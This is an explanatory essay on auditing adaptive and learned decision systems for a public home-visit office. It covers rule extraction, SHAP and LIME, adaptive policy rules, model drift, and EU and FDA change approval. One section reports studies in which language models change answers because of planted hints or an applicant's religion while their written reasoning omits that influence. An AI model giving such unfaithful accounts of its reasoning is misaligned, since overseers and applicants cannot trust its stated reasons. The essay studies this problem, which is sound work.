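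Liu compared two networks by dividing the number of rules they shared by the number of distinct rules in the two sets combined. The average over all pairs was 0.56, a substantial overlap. Liu then tested one pair with an overlap of 0.58 on 10,000 new states. The two rule sets never contradicted each other, but the networks chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, about as often as two coin tosses agree.

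The ranges may have been too coarse, since two networks can both mostly push left within one combination of ranges but do so in different parts of it. The fresh states also came from each network's own runs, and in the situations one network reached, the other nearly always pushed the same way. A real welfare score might not behave like this, but an inspector who compared only the rules would have thought these two networks much more alike than they were.

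Liu's six audit properties gave very different results:

| Property | What Liu checked | Result for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replays exactly | Passed |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log restores the original | Passed |
| Rule coverage | How often some rule applies | 98.3% of steps, for a controller built from all eight rule sets |
| Behavioural agreement | Whether two networks act alike in fresh states | 51.4% |
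| Composition quality | How well the combined controller performs | 206 out of 500, though four of the networks scored 500 alone |
| Value-model reliability | Whether estimates of each action's value are usable | Failed: a controller that relied on them scored 9 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a perfect log and rules for 98 per cent of situations while selling a poor controller.

How well the rules work also depends on which behaviour they describe. In a second toy task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, Liu first took the rules from actions the networks took during training, when they still chose partly at random. The combined controller scored −443, where −500 is the worst possible. When Liu instead took the rules from the action each network would choose once in use, the score rose to −142. An office that describes a learned controller should therefore describe the version that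 makes the decisions.

### Dividing up the credit for a decision

Feature-attribution methods give each fact in a file a number for how much it contributed to one result, rather than trying to describe the whole model. Suppose a risk score starts at 10 per cent. A recent discharge or a recorded fall raises it to 30 per cent, but having both raises it no further. Living alone adds 6 points. Mr Berg has all three, so his score is 36 per cent, and a nurse asks why it is so high.

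SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The discharge contributes 20 points if it is added before the fall and nothing if it is added after, so its share is 10. The fall also gets 10, and living alone gets 6. The shares add up to 26 points, the difference between Mr Berg's score and the starting score.

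The other method, LIME, makes altered copies of the file, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If only copies with a single change count, the formula gives these contributions:

| Fact | SHAP | LIME, single changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Recent discharge | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded fall | 10 | 0 |
| Lives alone | 6 | 6 |

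One method ranks living alone as the least important fact, while the other ranks it as the only important one. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP divides up the credit for the whole 26 points, while this version of LIME measures the effect of changing one fact. LIME's results also depend on how it weights the eight combinations of the three facts, and with equal weights it would produce the same numbers as SHAP.

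The analyst also has to decide what it means for a fact to be missing. This is easy for a fall, because a client may not have had one. But everyone has an age, so the method has to compare Mr Berg with somebody else. Comparing him with the average client would give his age a different contribution than comparing him with the average 80-year-old.

Even a correct attribution can mislead. If the fall was recorded by mistake, SHAP's figure suggests that correcting the record would lower Mr Berg's score by 10 points, but the score would stay at 36 because of the discharge. An office could also hide an awkward factor by choosing a method or setting that makes it look small. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that whoever provides such explanations can steer them in ways that others can't detect, and that an outsider usually learns more by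 testing the decisions directly. This is a serious problem because the Court of Justice requires an office to explain the procedure it actually applied.

Attribution methods for images have a similar problem. Rudin reproduces two heat maps that show which parts of a photograph a network used. One is supposed to explain why the picture shows a husky and the other why it might show a flute, but they look almost the same. Hatherley and colleagues defend such methods, but they cite an experiment in which the methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. An office can run a similar check by scrambling its model. If the explanation still looks the same, it doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

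### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is easy to read, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it does by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it before. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. It was 35.5 per cent when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer and 79.4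 per cent when the hint came from an answer key obtained without permission.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Young reports that similar experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025 found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, perhaps because the hints were more explicit or the judge more generous. A second way of judging raised Young's overall rate to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. An office needs to know how a supplier measured faithfulness before it can rely on the supplier's figure.

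Many models write a long draft before the reply that users see. Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the drafts but only 28.6 per cent of the replies, using a cruder keyword search. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93 per cent and zero. An office that stores only the replies would lose most of this evidence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider one answer and find an argument for it, and the written argument could then be real but incomplete. This is a fair point about exam questions, but it is less reassuring for an applicant if the omitted factor decided her case.

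*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found such omissions with ordinary questions that had no planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for them in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model suggest facts that might matter, made pairs of applications meant to differ in only one such fact, and compared the decisions of seven models. They counted a fact as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions significantly but was cited in the reasoning for no more than 30 per cent of the pairs that received different decisions.

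In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 loan applications with varying statements about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts too great a risk in one version and said good credit outweighed them in the other. A reviewer who read either decision alone would have seen a plausible financial argument.

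To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain facts without saying so, and the method caught 85 per cent of these biases. The method can find an influence only if a person or the model making the suggestions suggests testing for it. It also measures an effect across many applications, so it can't show whether religion decided one case. To find that out, the office would have to rerun the applicant's file many times with the sentence and many times without it, because a language model can give different answers to the same file.

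## Can written rules adapt?

An office can keep a written rule and state in advance how it will change, instead of trying to make a learned controller readable. The points rule with a threshold that moves between four and six already works this way. Economists and flood planners have worked on similar rules for decades, usually for decisions with much higher stakes than a list of home visits.

### Responses fixed in advance

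The best-known example is a formula for interest rates. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, considered how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, might set its short-term rate $i$:

$$i = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p - 2) + 2.$$

Here $p$ is inflation over the past year and $y$ is the gap between national output and its trend, both in per cent. With inflation at the 2 per cent target and output on trend, the rate is 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent above trend, the rate rises to 7.5 per cent without any change to the formula.

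Taylor's formula closely matched what the Federal Reserve did between 1987 and 1992, although the bank wasn't following it. The main exception was in 1987, when the bank cut rates after the stock market crash. Taylor didn't think a simple formula could cover such events, and he didn't want officials to apply his mechanically. Three months of data are too few to smooth out a brief jump in commodity prices, but three months is too long to leave the rate alone when a recession begins. Longer averages and more frequent updates would help, but fewer people would understand the formula. He still counted a policy as a rule if officials used judgement in carrying out a known plan, as opposed to discretion, where they decide from scratch each time.

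One of the formula's inputs, trend output, is a judgement. Nobody can observe it, so economists estimate it from forecasts of productivity and the workforce. If their estimate is 2 per cent too low, the formula sets the interest rate about one percentage point too high, and an auditor who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

Water planners must make decisions that last decades without knowing how fast the sea will rise. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, propose that planners choose which indicators to monitor (signposts) and the values at which they will act (triggers). Planners also estimate a "sell-by date" for each measure, when it will stop meeting its target. In a simplified example about the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water, the current plan lasts about 30 years. Raising the lake's level by 10 centimetres works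 until some time between 2050 and 2060, and raising it by 60 centimetres works until some time between 2070 and 2090. The government can therefore begin with cheap measures and use planning rules to keep the option of a higher lake open.

London's flood plan has triggers of this kind. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet about the plan, explains that the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier must be raised by the time the barrier closes an average of 50 times a year, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. An improved or new barrier must be ready before the water level at the barrier that has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year exceeds 6.5 metres.

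The dates depend on how fast the water rises. The Environment Agency brought the upstream deadline forward from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier option from 2050 to 2040 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The new deadlines may already be out of date. In August 2026 the agency published a summary of another monitoring review, and RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that London would need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned.

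A trigger is useful only if people can detect it well before the old measure fails, because building a new one takes years. Haasnoot and colleagues note that peak river flows vary so much naturally that a real change is hard to detect, whereas sea level and land use change gradually and make better signposts. The target must also be precise. The Dutch plan lasts 30 years if the government accepts a water shortage once in a century, but about 50 years if it accepts one every ten years.

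Somebody still has to act on an adaptive plan. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) analysed 238 papers and found that the method is moving from theory into practice, but long-term planning and funding remain a problem.

### The value of commitment

Taylor wanted officials to keep a rule for several years, because a rule has little effect on people's expectations if they think it will soon change. He was drawing on Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which showed that officials who always choose the best action for the current situation can get worse results than officials bound by a rule. This can happen even if everyone agrees on the goal and the officials know exactly what their actions will do.

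One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people believe the government would never protect houses there, they won't build any. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best choice. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for dams.

Their main example is inflation. Suppose unemployment, in per cent, is

$$u = 5 + 0.5(e - x),$$

where $x$ is inflation and $e$ is the inflation people expected. Suppose also that each point of unemployment costs society 16 units and that inflation costs $x^2$. (The numbers are invented, but the form of the equation is Kydland and Prescott's.)

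| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 80 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 64 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 112 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 96 |

If people expect no inflation, officials do best by surprising them with 4 per cent. People understand this, so they expect 4 per cent, and 4 per cent is still the officials' best choice. The loss is 96 every year, but it would be 80 if officials could bind themselves to zero inflation and people believed them.

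Officials can commit to a rule and still respond differently to different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that never allows flood relief from an "activist" rule, which sets different responses to different circumstances in advance, though both bind the government before a flood.

This is an argument against some learned controllers, since a controller that picks the best action every week is in the same position as Kydland and Prescott's officials. Kydland and Prescott also considered officials who keep re-estimating their model as people respond to each new policy. In most of their examples, the process settled on a policy worse than a rule, and in some it never settled and made the economy less stable. The risk score in Björkegren and colleagues' simulation had much the same problem, alternating between two bad formulas.

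The argument matters only where people adjust to what they expect a public body to do. The hospital can arrange Mrs Lind's discharge around the office's rules, though she can't. If the office always provides an extra visit for patients sent home without a care plan, the hospital has less reason to write plans. A firm rule against extra visits might change that, but until it did, some patients would go without a visit they needed.

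### A care home that adjusts itself

Zhong and colleagues combined written rules with a language model in a simulated care home with 30 residents. Each resident has a loneliness score from 0 to 1, which changes from day to day and depends partly on contact with other residents. The home has three settings:

- $\theta_s$, the intensity of social events for everyone, which starts at 1.0 and can't exceed 1.5
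- $\theta_t$, the loneliness score above which a resident qualifies for visits, which starts at 0.6 and can't fall below 0.4
- $\theta_p$, the chance that a qualifying resident gets a visit, which starts at 0.3 and can't exceed 0.5

Every seven days, a language model reads a description of each resident whose loneliness is above 0.6, typically 8 to 12 people. It rates each person's risk and their priority for events and for visits. The program then calculates the share of residents at high risk ($r$) and the average priorities for events ($p_s$) and visits ($p_v$). Fixed formulas, rather than the model, then change the settings. Each setting changes only in weeks that meet its condition.

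| Setting | Condition | Weekly change |
|---|---|---|
| Event intensity, $\theta_s$ | $p_s$ is above 0.75 and $r$ is above 0.40 | Up by $0.1\,p_s$ or 0.05, whichever is smaller |
| Visit threshold, $\theta_t$ | $p_v$ is above 0.75 and the threshold is still above 0.4 | Down by 0.02 |
| Chance of a visit, $\theta_p$ | $p_v$ is above 0.75 and the chance is still below 0.5 | Up by 0.05 |

For example, if the average priority for visits is 0.78 in the first week, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.58 and the chance of a visit rises from 30 to 35 per cent.

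Zhong and colleagues compared this design with four others. They ran each design for 200 days from four random starting points, or seeds, not used during development, and measured average loneliness at the end.

| Condition | How it chose the settings | Final loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | No events or visits | 0.717 |
| Fixed policy | Kept the three starting values | 0.674 |
| Ratings with a fixed response | Raised event intensity to 1.2 whenever $r$ exceeded 0.40 | 0.680 |
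| Direct model control | Let the language model choose all three settings | 0.687 |
| Formulas | Used the model's ratings in the formulas above | 0.607 |

Residents were about 12 per cent less lonely under the formulas than under direct control, and 10 per cent less lonely than under the fixed policy. Both differences are too large to be chance. Zhong and colleagues conclude that "auditability can be achieved without sacrificing performance". They attribute the result to the formulas changing settings in small, consistent steps, whereas the settings the model chose directly moved back and forth.

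### Did transparency cost nothing?

The experiment doesn't establish that written rules can adapt, because its formulas can only increase help. They cannot raise the visit threshold, lower the chance of a visit or make events less intense. In every run, the adaptive controller only increased visiting, until the chance of a visit reached its limit of 0.5 by day 134 and the threshold reached its limit of 0.4 by day 176. The event formula never operated, so event intensity stayed at 1.0.

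Residents may have been less lonely simply because they got more visits. Zhong and colleagues could have tested this by including a fixed policy that kept the threshold at 0.4 and the chance of a visit at 0.5 from the first day, but they didn't. That policy would probably have done at least as well as the formulas, without a language model. The comparison with the fixed policy they did use shows only that a generous programme reduces loneliness more than a modest one.

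The score also has no penalty for visits. Suppose ten residents have loneliness above 0.6 and 20 have loneliness above 0.4. On average, the home would make three visits per round at the starting settings ($10 \times 0.3$) and ten at the limits ($20 \times 0.5$). A real home would need staff for the seven extra visits, and the visiting office, with its 100 visits a week, would have to take them from somebody else.

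Direct model control was a weak baseline. It used llama3:8b, a small and now old language model, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one model and one style of prompt. The model was also allowed to reduce visits in a simulation where more visits help and have no price. A stronger model might have set visiting to the maximum in the first week. The experiment would need a strong opaque controller, such as one trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulated home, to show how much performance is lost by requiring transparency.

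It is also unclear what the ratings contributed, because both conditions that adjusted the settings from week to week used the language model. No condition applied the formulas to a simpler signal, such as the share of residents with loneliness above 0.6.

Zhong and colleagues used two of the four seeds to test how sensitive the results were to the parameter values they chose. Changing the risk threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 or 0.50 made no difference, and neither did changing the 0.05 cap on each step. They take this as evidence that the design is robust, but the risk threshold appears only in the event formula, which never operated, so changing it was unlikely to affect the results. The cap appears there too, and the results suggest it didn't affect the visit steps. Raising the priority threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 increased loneliness to 0.680, close to the result for the fixed policy.

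The results of the same test don't match the main results. With the original numbers, the two seeds gave 0.623 and 0.648. For all four seeds to average 0.607, the other two would have to average about 0.579, and the standard deviation would be at least about 0.03, but the main results give 0.020. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two sets of results come from different versions of the experiment, so both the size of the improvement and its cause are uncertain.

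A fairer test would count the cost of each visit, let the formulas reduce help as well as increase it, and compare them with the best fixed settings. Tuning mattered in the fishing simulation, where a written rule with better numbers produced as large a catch as a neural network.

### What a reader can find in the formulas

Most of these weaknesses are visible to anyone who reads the formulas, but the event formula has another that is easier to miss. Its step is always 0.05, although the term $0.1\,p_s$ suggests that the step grows as residents need events more. The step is the smaller of $0.1\,p_s$ and 0.05, and the formula operates only when $p_s$ is above 0.75, which puts $0.1\,p_s$ above 0.075. This does no harm in the simulation, but a council that approved a similar formula for benefits might wrongly believe that it had voted for help that rises with need.

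The risk condition may be impossible to meet in a typical week. If the language model assesses 12 of the 30 residents and rates all of them as high risk, $r$ is exactly 0.40, and the formula requires more than 0.40. (This assumes that $r$ is a share of all residents. In one example from day 120, the model assessed all 30.)

An inspector can also list every combination of settings the home could ever have. The two visit settings change in the same weeks. The chance of a visit reaches its limit after four steps and the threshold after ten, so these two settings have only 11 combinations. Event intensity can take 11 values between 1.0 and 1.5, which makes 121 combinations in all. The inspector could examine each one before the home opens, and a regulator that wanted to approve planned changes in advance would need much the same list.

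An auditor can establish that the home increased visits because $p_v$ was 0.755, but not why the language model gave the ratings behind that average. Suppose ten residents have an average priority of 0.745. If the model rates one of them 0.8 instead of 0.7, the average rises to 0.755 and the whole home gets more visits. The model can give a reason for that rating, but model-written reasons often leave out what influenced the answer.

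Even so, a rating is easier to check than a whole policy. Nurses could rate the same 50 residents without seeing the model's answers, and the auditor could compare the two sets of ratings. The limits also contain the damage from bad ratings. If the model gave every resident the highest priority for visits every week, visiting would reach its maximum after ten weeks and stay there. If it gave everyone the lowest, the home would keep its starting settings, and residents who needed more help wouldn't get it.

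In the simulation, the program has an exact loneliness score for each resident and uses it to decide who qualifies for a visit. In a real home, somebody would have to measure loneliness, and a measurement error could deny a resident a visit no matter how well the formulas worked.

### A new rule for each decision

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, give the language model the job of writing the rules. Their system makes each decision in four steps:

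1. A language model reads a description of the situation and proposes five rules.
2. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses one of them.
3. The language model uses the chosen rule to decide on an action.
4. The language model writes an explanation.

In one task, the system decides when to issue a limited number of heat warnings over a season. On a day with four warnings left and a heat index of 107°F, the language model might propose a rule to issue a warning whenever at least three remain and the index is above 105°F. Both conditions are met, so the system issues a warning.

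To choose among the rules, the network gives each one a score $\alpha$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{rule } i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\alpha_j}}.$$

If the five scores are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first rule has a 56 per cent chance of being selected, the second 21 per cent and the others about 8 per cent each, so two identical days can get different rules.

During training, the network receives a reward for good results, such as fewer people in hospital, and up to one extra point for a clear rule. A language model scores the rule by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the rule is enough to predict the best action, whether it contains enough detail about the current situation, and whether it is compatible with the action chosen. Each yes is worth a third of a point.

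Tec and colleagues tested the system in three simulations, one of the heat warnings and two of allocating wireless monitors to new mothers, which used patient data from Uganda and Boston. After 2,000 training steps, the system outperformed both a language model reasoning by itself and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method trained for the same number of steps, in all three simulations. With 50 times as many steps, PPO overtook the system in both monitor tasks but not in the heat task.

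The right comparison depends on where the learning happens. Extra steps are easy to run in a simulation, so an office with a good simulator would compare the fully trained versions, and readable rules would then perform worse in two of the three tasks. If each step is a decision about a real patient, learning quickly matters much more. The language model probably helps here because it already has some information about heat and illness, while PPO starts with only numbers.

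In a survey, 40 people generally preferred the system's explanations to those of a language model without the rule-selection step. Surveys of this kind don't show whether the explanations are faithful.

Another test gives a reason to doubt that the rule always determines the action. Tec and colleagues removed the reward for clear rules in the heat task. The rules then scored lower with the judge on usefulness for predicting the best action and on specificity to the situation, but the health results held steady or improved slightly. If vaguer rules lead to equally good decisions, part of each decision probably comes from something other than the rule. This is possible because the language model also receives the full description and its own earlier notes when it applies the rule. The judge's third question didn't help, since the answer was always yes.

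An office could prevent this by having ordinary code apply the chosen rule. A program can check whether three warnings remain and whether the index is above 105°F without any other information.

### Where the opacity remains

The care home and the heat-warning system both use a language model and written rules, but people wrote the care home's rules before the first decision.

| Design | What an outsider can read in advance | What remains hard to inspect |
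|---|---|---|
| Taylor's formula | The whole formula | The estimate of trend output, and when officials will depart from the formula |
| Thames flood plan | The triggers and the options | The projections, and which option the government will choose |
| Care-home formulas | The formulas and their limits | The language model's ratings |
| Rule-bottleneck system | The task and the permitted actions | Why the model proposed those five rules, why the network preferred one, and whether that rule decided the action |

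The rule-bottleneck system can record the five proposals, their scores and the chosen rule for every decision. But it writes a new rule for each decision, and that rule doesn't bind later ones. In Taylor's terms, this is closer to discretion. Mrs Lind could learn which rule the office had applied to her but not which one it would apply next week, and the hospital would have no stable policy to plan around.

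A version with more commitment would let the network choose only from a list of, say, 20 rules that the council had approved. People could then read everything the system could do, and ordinary code could apply the rule the network chose. They still couldn't read why the network had chosen rule 7 for Mrs Lind instead of rule 12, which might have given her a visit.

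## Can a system that keeps changing be audited?

An audit describes only the version of a system that the auditor tested. The auditor can test the system again after every change, but that is expensive, so regulators and statisticians have looked for ways to audit many versions at once.

Some laws set how long an audit remains valid. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the automated tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested what can happen to such a result over a year if the tool depends on another company's language model.

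### Four models, one year later

Facchini had language models from five providers act as a venture capital fund. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest had attended the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to the models in total.

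By the second round, Facchini could no longer access three of the four models from 2025. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's no longer offered it through the same access route. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. In 2025, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average (0.47 standard deviations). A year later, with an identical prompt, the gap had fallen to €12,966 (0.37 standard deviations).

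That drop is weak evidence by itself. It is statistically significant if the 5,400 answers per round are treated as independent, but not once the test accounts for their covering only 36 founder names. The nine effects Facchini measured, taken together, are stronger evidence of change (p = 0.005). For example, an advantage for founders with French names seems to have disappeared. Nothing in the 2025 responses identifies the model that produced them, so Facchini can show that behaviour changed under the same model name, but not why.

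Even a year may be too long. The elite advantage in GPT-4.1 barely changed between September and October 2026, but in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 it grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations over the same five weeks.

Every model favoured elite founders in every round of the main test. An auditor who reported in 2025 that language models prefer elite universities would still have been right in 2026, but might have been checking the wrong measure. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. A regulator who monitored only the amounts would have recorded a large improvement, even though the gap in funding rates had widened.

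### What carries over to a public office

None of these figures predicts how a model would rank people for home visits, but the dependence on the provider carries over. Facchini read the public terms and documentation of six companies and found that their stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months for their main models, and both gave three months' notice for the models in the study. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in a changelog.

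An office that ranked its clients with such a model could therefore pass an audit in March and be using a different model in October, without anyone at the office having decided to change it. The office could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour). Facchini examined only standard terms, so a large public buyer might also be able to negotiate a fixed version and a longer notice period.

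Otherwise, Facchini advises organisations to record which model answered each request and to repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a change. Announcements won't cover every change. OpenAI acknowledges that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. The office could also rerun the same 500 test files every week. If the model's answers normally change on three files and one week they change on 40, the office should find out why before it sends out Monday's list.

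### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also approve a system together with the changes it will undergo. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For systems such as welfare scores, these requirements apply from December 2027. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

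Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a system that continues to learn after deployment needs no new assessment for changes that the supplier determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" (European Commission, *Recital 128*).

The visiting office's supplier might plan to refit the system every Sunday with the same 12 inputs and 20 per cent cut-off. The plan could also let the office use a new version only if no district's error rate has risen by more than two percentage points. Refits within these limits would need no new assessment. Adding postcode as a thirteenth input would fall outside the plan and would need a new assessment if it affected compliance.

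An auditor could use an approved plan to check whether a change was allowed, but Mrs Lind could not learn from it why she was refused a nurse under this Sunday's version when she would have got one under last Sunday's. It's also possible that nobody independent reviewed the plan, because Article 43(2) lets suppliers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including welfare scores, do the assessment themselves.

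### Where the line is hard to draw

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), discusses several difficult cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, and its personnel department regularly retrains it on the past twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the retrained system may treat some groups worse. In another version, the department uses a setting provided by the supplier to lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without changing any code. The supplier might also replace the language model inside the product with a newer one, as the providers in Facchini's study did.

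Whether these changes are substantial depends heavily on what was foreseen in the first assessment. As CERRE points out, suppliers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A supplier that wants to avoid new assessments has a reason to describe future changes as loosely as it can. A plan with wording such as "performance may vary as data change" would cover almost anything, so a useful plan needs limits that an auditor can measure.

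Even precise limits can fail when systems depend on each other. In the paper's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, from another supplier, monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. But the second supplier tested its alarm with the old estimates. If a patient's estimated risk is now lower, an alarm that would have sounded last month may not sound, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Each supplier can show that it followed the rules, so someone at the hospital has to test the systems together.

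The paper recommends that routine updates normally stay exempt from new assessments. It also suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. CERRE's members include companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the paper's series. Companies that update their products constantly would benefit from the exemption, but the periodic checks would be a burden to them. For a score that changes 52 times a year, the checks seem the more important of the two proposals.

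### The American version for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance, through predetermined change control plans. It normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that wants to change a device generally has to apply again. This process suits a hip implant better than software that improves with data, so the agency proposed the plans in 2019.

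In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer sets out the modifications it intends to make and the method it will use to develop them (FDA, 2024). The agency reviews the plan together with the device. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

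Most manufacturers of AI devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). One possible reason is that a manufacturer has to know years ahead what it will want to change and how it will test the result.

Under the American system, a company whose software detects tumours can test each new version on scans with confirmed diagnoses. A welfare office deciding whom to visit would find this hard to copy, because it doesn't know which of the people it passed over needed a visit unless it has visited some of them at random. Without that information, it could write a limit on errors into its plan but couldn't check whether a new version stayed within it.

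### Auditing a whole class of versions

An auditor who wants to cover future versions has to know which are possible. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) have the model's owner declare a class of models that the owner might switch to and give the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions. The auditor measures one property of these decisions, then looks for models in the declared class that share it. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class.

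They concentrate on statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often people get a favourable decision. Suppose the office uses its current score to send visits to 6 per cent of clients in the north of the city and 4 per cent in the south, a gap of two percentage points, and the auditor allows a tolerance of half a point. A new version must then have a gap between 1.5 and 2.5 points to qualify. A version with a gap of 0.4 points doesn't qualify, although it treats the two areas more equally, because the method preserves the gap found in the first audit. If that gap was the problem, the council needs to set a maximum gap instead.

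For a class of $N$ models, the number of cases an auditor needs in order to find one that qualifies is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{8N}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong result. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases. Allowing a million models instead of a thousand increases it by only about 60 per cent when $\delta$ is 5 per cent. An office can therefore ask for a lot of freedom to change its score at a modest cost, but it pays heavily for precision. Finding every model that qualifies takes more cases than finding one, and for some unlimited classes no number of cases is enough.

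Ajarra and Basu tested the method on the COMPAS records and on data about students' performance, replacing a simpler model with a neural network or a random forest. They approximated each class by drawing a limited number of models from it. With 1,000 cases, they report an estimation error of 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student data. They also write that the error for qualifying models stayed below their tolerance of half a point, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless the two measure different things. With an error of 2.3 points, the auditor in the office's example couldn't distinguish a gap of two points from no gap.

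Even a perfect result would guarantee only that the gap stays about the same. Two scores can each lead to visits for 6 per cent of clients in the north and 4 per cent in the south without selecting any of the same clients. After an update, Mrs Lind could lose her visit to her neighbour without any change in the gap, and the audit would not explain that choice or show whether it was an improvement.

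### Checking only the disagreements

An office that wants to know whether an update makes its decisions worse can compare the new version directly with the old one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that if two versions make the same decision about a case, they are either both right or both wrong. Such cases can't affect the difference between their error rates, so nobody has to check them.

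Suppose the office runs both versions of its score on 10,000 files, and each version says "visit" or "no visit" for each person. They agree on 9,700 files and disagree on 300. Nurses then assess those 300 people. In 160 cases the new version was right and the old one wrong, and in the other 140 it was the reverse. The change in the error rate is

$$\frac{140-160}{10{,}000} = -0.002,$$

so the new version makes 0.2 percentage points fewer errors.

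The office can save more work by checking a random 100 of the 300. If the new version is wrong in 47 of them and the old one in 53, the estimated change is

$$\frac{300}{10{,}000}\times\frac{47-53}{100} = -0.0018.$$

The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the new version is unlikely to be more than about 0.4 points worse. If the office tolerates a loss of up to one point, it can approve the update. If the nurses had checked files drawn from all 10,000, they would have needed about 3,300 assessments for the same precision, because the versions agreed on most files.

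Sometimes the office needs no assessments. If the old and new versions disagree on only 60 of the 10,000 files, the new version's accuracy across all 10,000 can be at most 0.6 percentage points lower, even if it is wrong in all 60 cases.

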